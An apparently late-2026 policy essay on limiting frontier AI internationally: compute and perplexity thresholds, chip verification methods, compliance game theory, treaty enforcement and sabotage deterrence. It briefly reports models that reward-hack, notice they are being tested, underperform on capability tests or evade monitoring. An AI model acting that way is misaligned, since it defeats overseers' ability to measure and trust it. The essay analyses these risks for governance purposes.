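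The protection of the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to little more than research and exchanging information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol named the chemicals responsible, set a timetable for cutting them and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Some of the same diplomats negotiated both treaties. Frontier AI, like those chemicals, has few producers. However, chemical companies could develop substitutes for the banned products, while a company told not to build a better model has nothing comparable to sell.

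Talks on autonomous weapons are a closer but discouraging parallel. Governments began them at the UN in 2014. In 2023 Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, but on 24 November 2026 he was still asking for negotiations to start. The 27 countries that promised thresholds in Seoul never produced them either. Amodei's warning about swarms of agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months, so an agreement that progressed as slowly as the weapons talks would come far too late.

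Another declaration of concern would add very little, because governments have been making them since 2023. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is more promising, because officials will have to decide what to report in order to use it. If they agreed on a written definition of a reportable incident, it would be the first AI threshold both countries had accepted, although crossing it would only trigger a phone call.

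## What a limit would measure and how violations would be detected

Negotiators who want a numerical limit in an AI agreement first have to decide what to measure. The limit could apply to the operations in a training run, the chips a developer owns, or a model's scores on tests of ability. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another option, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. None of these measures danger directly, and the ones that are easiest to check are generally the least closely related to the dangers people fear.

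### Why a compute threshold drifts

Most thresholds already in law are based on the number of operations used in training. A developer plans a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take, and an outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. California and New York set their thresholds for frontier models at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the European Union presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴.

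The highest of these thresholds now misses many of the models that legislators had in mind. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers.

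The company's largest models may still be above the line. In the LessWrong discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions such as Fable 5, which he guessed took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models over time because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of C operations allows, after t years, a model that would have needed C × 3ᵗ operations at the start. A cap of 10²⁴ would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). After a little over four years, it would allow the equivalent of 10²⁶. To hold ability constant, the authority would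 have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. It would also need a good estimate of the rate, which developers know better than any regulator.

Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, as Anthropic suggests, would offset about two years of drift at that rate. Nesov guesses at a similar rate for 2026, with the year's new methods worth a factor of about three.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

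OpenAI's perplexity figures are the best public evidence on the recent pace. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

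OpenAI published scores for 13 models, tested on code from its own codebase. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average probability that GPT-3.5 gave the right token was 37%, compared with 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

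In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean a compute cap now drifts seven times as fast. Loss can fall because a developer used more operations, used them better, or both, and the scores alone cannot separate the two. The sudden change may also reflect a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the extra hardware it had acquired. If so, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the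 curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

Indexes that combine many tests of ability have not shown the same break. On 5 December, METR suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better predictor of text does not gain equally on every task (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). The suggestion came in a research note that METR described as less thoroughly vetted than its usual reports. The historical threefold gain is still the most defensible assumption for a treaty drafter. It produces a tenfold gain in about two years, but the 2026 figures justify planning for one that comes sooner.

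### The proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores on 22 November to propose a new kind of limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits" until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Sam Altman backed the proposal and said he hoped the field could agree on such limits (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

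One large advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that it would catch gains from better training methods, which lower a model's perplexity even if the number of operations stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. An inspector could therefore report a violation before a company had turned the model into an agent.

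Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.732 in November. At the rate METR calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, which leaves until early 2027 to agree on a limit at that level.

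It would be hard to say what the limit protected against. Pachocki admits he does not know what the new capabilities will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A perplexity threshold would avoid one fault of a compute threshold, its drift, but would be just as arbitrary a marker of where danger begins.

### Kaplan's objections

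Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss figures, praised OpenAI for sharing its data, and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His most convincing objection is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's loss scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

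| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Loss also did not track capability across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned that progress from sources other than larger pretraining runs would make regulation more diffuse and complex.

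Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They might change how they adjust the model at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or leave a mismatch between the format of their data and that of the test. These changes don't have to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. But to lower its score on a capability index, according to 机器之心's summary of the argument, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

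Finally, he fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score itself. The evidence is a set of misalignment scores that Anthropic published for four models that went through the later stages of training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. This is thin support, because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show signs of detecting that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary and that stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

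Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models are equally uncertain about a word, with a total loss of 1.5, the one that splits it into two tokens scores 0.75 per token, while the one that splits it into three scores 0.5. Applying the same per-token limit to both companies would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would correct this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text. An outside body should keep that text secret, because a developer who knew what it contained could exclude similar material from its training data to raise its measured loss.

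These arguments rule out a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements". Mowshowitz names the same two main flaws, that perplexity misses half of training and that scores aren't comparable, but still thinks every frontier developer should publish its scores. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indexes, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

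### Testing ability and counting chips

Tests of ability come closest to measuring what voters and ministers care about, such as whether a model can break into a power company's network. But a model must exist before anyone can test it, and testers are struggling to keep up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which would make a good result less reassuring.

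The timing of a test matters as much as its quality. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while the strongest model it had released, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A law that required testing only before release would not yet have required a test of the stronger model, although staff were already using it. Kaplan relies on embedded evaluators to cover models in internal use.

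A cap on chips would be the simplest rule to check. It would limit how quickly a developer can train but not how much, because even a small cluster can finish a large run given enough time. One advantage over a cap on each training run is that it would also slow experiments, the production of artificial training data and reinforcement learning, even when no single run is very large. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because companies need it for all of this work.

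### How long a forbidden run takes

A training run's duration is the number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each chip. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers have long used for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

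| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (draft treaty requires approval) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty bans anything larger) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ (Californian and New York threshold) | 495 years | 8 years | 29 days |

The shortest times are theoretical because nobody can spread such a small run efficiently over 100,000 chips. The table gives five years for 16 chips, while the draft treaty gives two because it assumes that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is possible with less precise arithmetic. At that speed, all the times in the table would be 60% shorter.

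Suppose training methods become ten times as efficient. A model that used to take 10²⁴ operations then takes 10²³, so 1,000 chips can train it in three days and 16 chips can train it in six months, or in about ten weeks at the treaty's faster speed. The run also moves from the treaty's banned category to the one that only needs approval. After a second tenfold gain, the model would take 10²² operations, and 16 chips could train it in 18 days. At that level, a developer no longer has to tell anyone about the run.

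The threshold therefore determines how small a cluster inspectors must be able to find. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year takes about 7,900 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ takes 79. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, those numbers fall to 790 and 8, and eight chips fit in a single server. A rule at 10²⁶ could exempt almost everyone, but by Anthropic's account it would miss many frontier models. The draft treaty's rule would cover them, but inspectors would have to look for clusters that fit in one rack.

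This is why backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such framework, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters sooner, and another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, because the threat depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He estimates that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the new methods, far more than a hidden rack could perform.

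### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether anyone has hidden chips, whether the owners of known chips account for everything those chips do, whether the declared work happened as the developer described it, and whether the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. A violator needs to evade detection on only one of these. It could train a forbidden model in a secret building or during spare hours at a declared site, disguise the training as permitted work, or hand over a different model for testing.

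*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares many of the same methods and estimates how soon each could work. Both reports assume that the violator may be a wealthy state.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | How much computing power each owner has | Could start now, more easily for new chips |
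| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, and chips that leave | The building and its equipment | Now, if states let inspectors in |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that move | Possibly only a general location | Needs more secure chips |
| Satellite images and energy data | Large undeclared sites | Little that is not already visible | Now, as a supplement |
| Workload records, partly re-run | Training disguised as other work | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the computer that re-runs them | Needs trusted computers that do not yet exist |
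| Power meters and similar sensors | Work missing from the records | When and how hard the chips run | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Work that differs from the records | Data passing between chips, unless the device keeps it confidential | One version in perhaps two years, stronger ones later |
| Security features in chips | The most detail about what a chip does | Potentially all its work | Years, and some chips may need replacing |
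| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know about | Anything that staff know about, unless rules narrow it | Now |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | The target's secrets, and the agency's sources if it shares them | Now |

### Finding the chips

A registry would begin with manufacturers' sales records and owners' declarations, and inspectors would then check that the chips were where the owners said. It could miss chips that were bought before it began or smuggled in. In a country with a million chips, a 1% error would leave 10,000 unaccounted for, and those could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days. A registry with a small percentage error might therefore be adequate for enforcing a high threshold but useless for a low one.

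Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, whereas a covert building may be hard to recognise, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. To track chips already in circulation, Scher and colleagues would combine customs, sales and power consumption data with mandatory reporting, tip-offs, intelligence and short-notice inspections.

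On-site inspection needs almost no new technology. Inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and set up cameras to check that none are removed. They learn a good deal about the owner's equipment this way, but nothing about what the chips are computing. They can also inspect only the places they are allowed to enter.

In principle, chips could report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the servers would time its replies. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. This would avoid an on-site visit and might reveal only the chip's general area. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and somebody who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Current chips do not protect their keys well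 enough to stop a state from extracting them.

Satellites and electricity records are better at finding large sites than small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a small city. A thousand need less than a megawatt, as do many ordinary factories. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, and no satellite or grid operator would notice them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat such data as a supplement to the six main layers of verification.

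### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the owner can record every job the chips run and use the records to show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden one. Specialists call this compute accounting. A lower threshold requires more precise records. A site with 10,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If its records leave 5% of that unexplained, the owner could hide a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than two months, while a run of 10²⁶ would take 16 years to hide.

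An owner could also falsify the records. To check them, an inspector could rerun a few stretches of a training run from saved snapshots on another computer and see whether the results match. The inspector would need the developer's code, data and weights, so neither country would allow this except on a computer that both could inspect and guard. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Researchers also have to rule out data and code that a cheat has designed to pass a partial check.

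Power meters and similar sensors can show whether the records leave anything out. If a cluster draws far more power than its declared jobs should need, it is probably running undeclared jobs. Inspectors would first have to know how efficiently an honest owner could run each declared job, since a dishonest one could blame the extra power use on poor engineering. They would also need tamper-proof enclosures around the equipment.

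A network tap reads the data that chips exchange. Training on many chips generates heavy traffic between them, and a device that both sides had vetted could compare that traffic with the declared job. Engineers could fit some versions to chips that companies already own, but the strongest versions require new hardware around the chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one design in this family, a secure processor that attaches to the chip and can save snapshots of its memory, could be ready to fit in less than two years. Baker and colleagues still listed taps among the unfinished work in 2025.

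Security features inside the chip could reveal the most. Secure boot lets a chip start only approved software. With Confidential Computing, the chip runs programs in a protected area and can prove which program it ran. Some chips already have commercial versions of these features, which protect customers from thieves. Protecting an agreement from the chip's owner is much harder, especially if the owner's government can influence the factory. Inspectors would have to compare the physical layout of sample chips with their published designs, and countries might have to replace chips they could not secure.

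Limiting the connections between chips is simpler and needs no access to code. When a trillion-weight model is trained across several sites, each full exchange of updates can be about 2 terabytes, at two bytes per weight, while a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside it, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only physical access and minor changes to existing technology.

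Bandwidth limits would help enforce a high cap but do little to enforce the draft treaty's lower one. A single group of 128 chips with no outside connection could complete 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months, but would need 62 years for 10²⁶. Developers are also finding ways to train over slower connections, which would weaken bandwidth limits further.

### Making sure it is the right model

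Under rules about capability, perplexity or safety testing, a developer could submit a weaker model for testing and use a stronger one, so an inspector has to show that the tested model is the one in use. The most promising method is to run the test in a protected area of a chip, which would accept only software that both sides had approved and would confirm that the weights matched those in use elsewhere. This would keep the weights hidden from the inspector and the test hidden from the developer. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this method soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist an attack by a state.

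Even then, the inspector would know only that the right model had produced the score. The developer might have adjusted the model's training to make its perplexity score worse, or the model might have detected that it was taking a capability test and performed below its ability. Neither the protected area nor any of the other devices solves these problems.

### Relying on people

Whistleblowers and interviews can uncover violations that no sensor would record, including research that takes place in conversation. Baker and colleagues say that how well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 100 people and 18% with 10. Real colleagues influence each other, and a state can threaten their families, so the true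 chances could be much lower. These methods will also become weaker if AI does more of the research and secret projects need fewer people.

An interviewer can look for inconsistencies between several people's accounts, but a practised liar may go undetected. Better lie detectors might help inspectors, but they would also help a government that wanted to interrogate dissidents. Both methods put trade and military secrets at risk, so Baker and colleagues would have whistleblowers report only narrowly defined violations, and do so in private.

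Intelligence agencies could look for violations without anyone's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders and breaking into networks, and they could start before any agreement existed. But other countries may not believe what an agency says if it won't reveal how it knows, and spying on a partner can damage the trust that the agreement depends on. Outsiders can't tell how good the agencies are at detecting these violations.

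The main strength of combining these methods is that they are largely independent. A project that avoided the registry would still need electricity and staff, which could reveal it. A project hidden inside a declared data centre would have to deceive the accountants and also keep its engineers from reporting it.

### Limits that inspectors could check now

With present tools, inspectors could check crude limits on large clusters if governments let them in. They could count the chips at declared sites, make sure none were removed, and confirm that a cluster was switched off. A shutdown is much easier to check than a rule about what running chips may do. Inspectors could also verify a training cap of around 10²⁶ operations sooner than a lower one, because a violator would need thousands of chips and small errors in the inspectors' accounting would be tolerable. The cap would have to fall as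 training methods improved, and each cut would make checking harder.

A country can already use rules on testing within its borders if its companies admit evaluators. Evaluators embedded in a company can see which model it is using and test that model before release, without any special chips. They could also check the model's perplexity and how the company trained it, which would make Kaplan's tricks harder to use undetected.

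If the United States and China both insist on keeping their code and weights secret, it will take years of engineering before they can let each other run large data centres for ordinary customers with proof that nobody is training a forbidden model there. Verifying the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would require most of that technology or very intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often substitute for devices, and the treaty would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. That would make an early agreement possible but expose more secrets.

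No device can detect violations of a ban on research or of a limit on how fast AI improves itself. An inspector would have to know what a company's researchers were trying to do and how much of their work AI was doing. Evaluators working inside a willing company could find this out, but in a rival country it would require interviewing scientists and protecting those who talked, and no government has yet offered such protection.

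## Whether governments would keep an agreement, and what could be done to a violator

Two governments can both race to superintelligence even if each would prefer that neither did. Whether they do depends largely on what each expects to gain by racing alone. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show this with numbers. The invented scores below give the value of each outcome to one state, whose rival faces the same choice.

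| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. A state that restrains itself can expect 4p. If racing alone is worth 3, a state that races can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. A government that sees a 60% chance of its rival keeping an agreement will therefore race, although it would prefer that neither did. If racing alone is worth 5, a state that races can expect 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p, so it will race even if it trusts its rival completely.

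If racing alone scores 3, the two states are in what game theorists call a trust dilemma, and if it scores 5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it is so dangerous that a state would do better under mutual restraint than by racing alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty for a halt, go further and call the incentive to cheat "illusory". Someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone would score racing near 0 whether or not the rival also races, and would then choose restraint even with a rival that probably won't reciprocate.

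President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a score of 5. Dario Amodei is harder to score. He thinks careful developers could make the risk very small, which makes racing alone more valuable, so it makes sense that he wants governments to be able to verify each other's commitments.

Each government must also guess its rival's scores. If Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing values racing alone at 5, it cannot put p above 60%, so it will race even if its own score is 3. A government's fear of superintelligence therefore helps only if its rival knows about it. Public warnings can help show that fear, but a government that planned to race would also want its rival to think it was afraid.

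The terms of an agreement can reduce the trust it requires by making it less rewarding to race alone. If racing alone scores 3.5, a state must be more than 80% confident that the other side will comply. If it scores 3, the threshold falls to 67%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race.

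### Making cheating costly

Inspections and penalties can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and the chance of detection is d. Its average gain from cheating is (1 − d)G − dL, which is negative when d is greater than G/(G + L). In the table, a state that cheats on a compliant rival moves from 4 to 5, so G is 1. If the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater drops from 4 to 2, so L is 2. With these values, any chance of detection above one third makes cheating worse on average than complying.

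A more detailed model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a similar figure. A 32% chance of discovering a secret project before it succeeds is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, even though the project would succeed 68% of the time. At that level, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. To reduce the cheater's chance of success to 10%, they would have to find violations in roughly five months on average. States might refuse to join an agreement with such demanding inspections. In the model, both sides racing is also a stable outcome, so good inspections make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

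The required chance of detection rises quickly if cheating could bring a very large gain:

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if detected (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 2 | 98% |
| 100 | 200 | 33% |

If superintelligence would bring lasting military dominance, the third row is the realistic one, and no inspectorate is likely to detect 98% of violations. Raising the penalty would help, but a state that expects to dominate everyone else may not believe that anyone could impose it.

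Violations also have to be detected early enough to stop them. Suppose that inspectors discover 90% of violations, but other governments can stop only 30% of those before the cheater has won. The chance of stopping a violation in time is then 27%, which is too low even for the first row. Scher and colleagues accept this danger by letting countries keep their chips, although a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. A country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed for such a run, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

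However, finishing a training run would not guarantee that a violator wins. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with many of its advantages taking years to have practical effects. If he is right, G is smaller and other governments have longer to respond, which makes a limit easier to enforce but weakens the case for a strict one.

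### The draft agreement's enforcement articles

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects another of cheating notifies that member and the US–Chinese Executive Council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the Council can order an inspection under Article X, and the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

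Article XII defines these actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence could take them on its own authority, against members or non-members. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, freezing assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

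These articles would work best against countries other than the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so either of those two could block an inspection of its own sites, and apparently also a finding that it had cheated. The remaining option is Article XII, under which the accuser decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough to justify an attack. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the attacker can veto any criticism of it.

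The least believable provision is the promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power that had just lost its data centres to an air strike might well not regard the strike as a lawful inspection measure, especially if it had not broken the agreement. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks, and many lawyers would not count a training run as one. Scher and colleagues include the threat of a strike because they think it deters better if everyone knows about it in advance.

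### Penalties against a great power

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He notes that reputation matters most to a state that still needs to trade with others, and that a country with far better AI than everyone else might not need to.

Other members could stop selling chips and AI services to a violator. This would be a serious threat to most countries, since few can make advanced chips. It is a weaker threat to China, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. An agreement that relaxed those controls would give China something to lose by cheating, but also more chips to use if it did cheat. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to retaliate with something other than chips, since the United States designs most of the leading ones. It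 could, for example, withhold the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

Broader economic sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them as well as the violator, and those countries' exporters would press for exemptions. Sanctions also take effect over months or years, so they are better suited to punishing a state that refuses inspections for a long time than to stopping one that expects to finish a forbidden model in a month.

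The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. But the United States and China are two of its five permanent members, and any permanent member can veto such a resolution. The General Assembly could condemn either country but could not compel anyone to act. The Council could do more about a smaller violator if no permanent member protected it.

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger measures that their draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large chip clusters that would let either side shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would take effect much faster than sanctions, and a shutdown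 would not require an invasion. But each government would be giving its rival the power to cripple its AI services during an unrelated dispute, and hackers would try to use the same switches.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Without such switches, a state could try to disable a rival's data centres by sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a great power would disable a rival's project, if it could, rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that neither side should seek such control because each knows this. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attack.

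A state would start by covertly interfering with a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its computers.

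One difficulty is deciding when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an imprecise line can still deter. They point out that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. But the automation of research increases gradually, so it is harder to notice than a national blackout. Amodei thinks this automation is already under way, and no government is publicly known to have responded with sabotage.

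David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that sabotage may also do too little damage. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restore one after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the two countries' sabotage slowed both AI programmes without stopping either. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A delay of that length might be enough for a rival that only wanted to catch up, but enforcing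 a halt for decades would require repeated attacks.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely deterrence is to work against the United States. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of success. The inputs are personal judgements, but even putting each at 80% would give only 51%.

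MAIM also conflicts with ordinary computer security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a balance is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. A company that protects its models from criminals also makes them harder for a foreign government to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Even a cyberattack could start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US government's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than launch one.

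The accuser might also be wrong. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. False accusations could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies raise an alarm in 80% of years with a project and 10% of years without one. In 1,000 such years they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an attack after any given alarm would probably hit an innocent country. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Arnold argues that a government that expects a mistaken attack has a reason to strike first.

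Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since frightened governments may consider sabotage whether or not anyone has written a strategy for it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and states that its strategy does not restrict the pace of AI. These proposals would make a war over AI less likely but would leave nobody to stop a violator.

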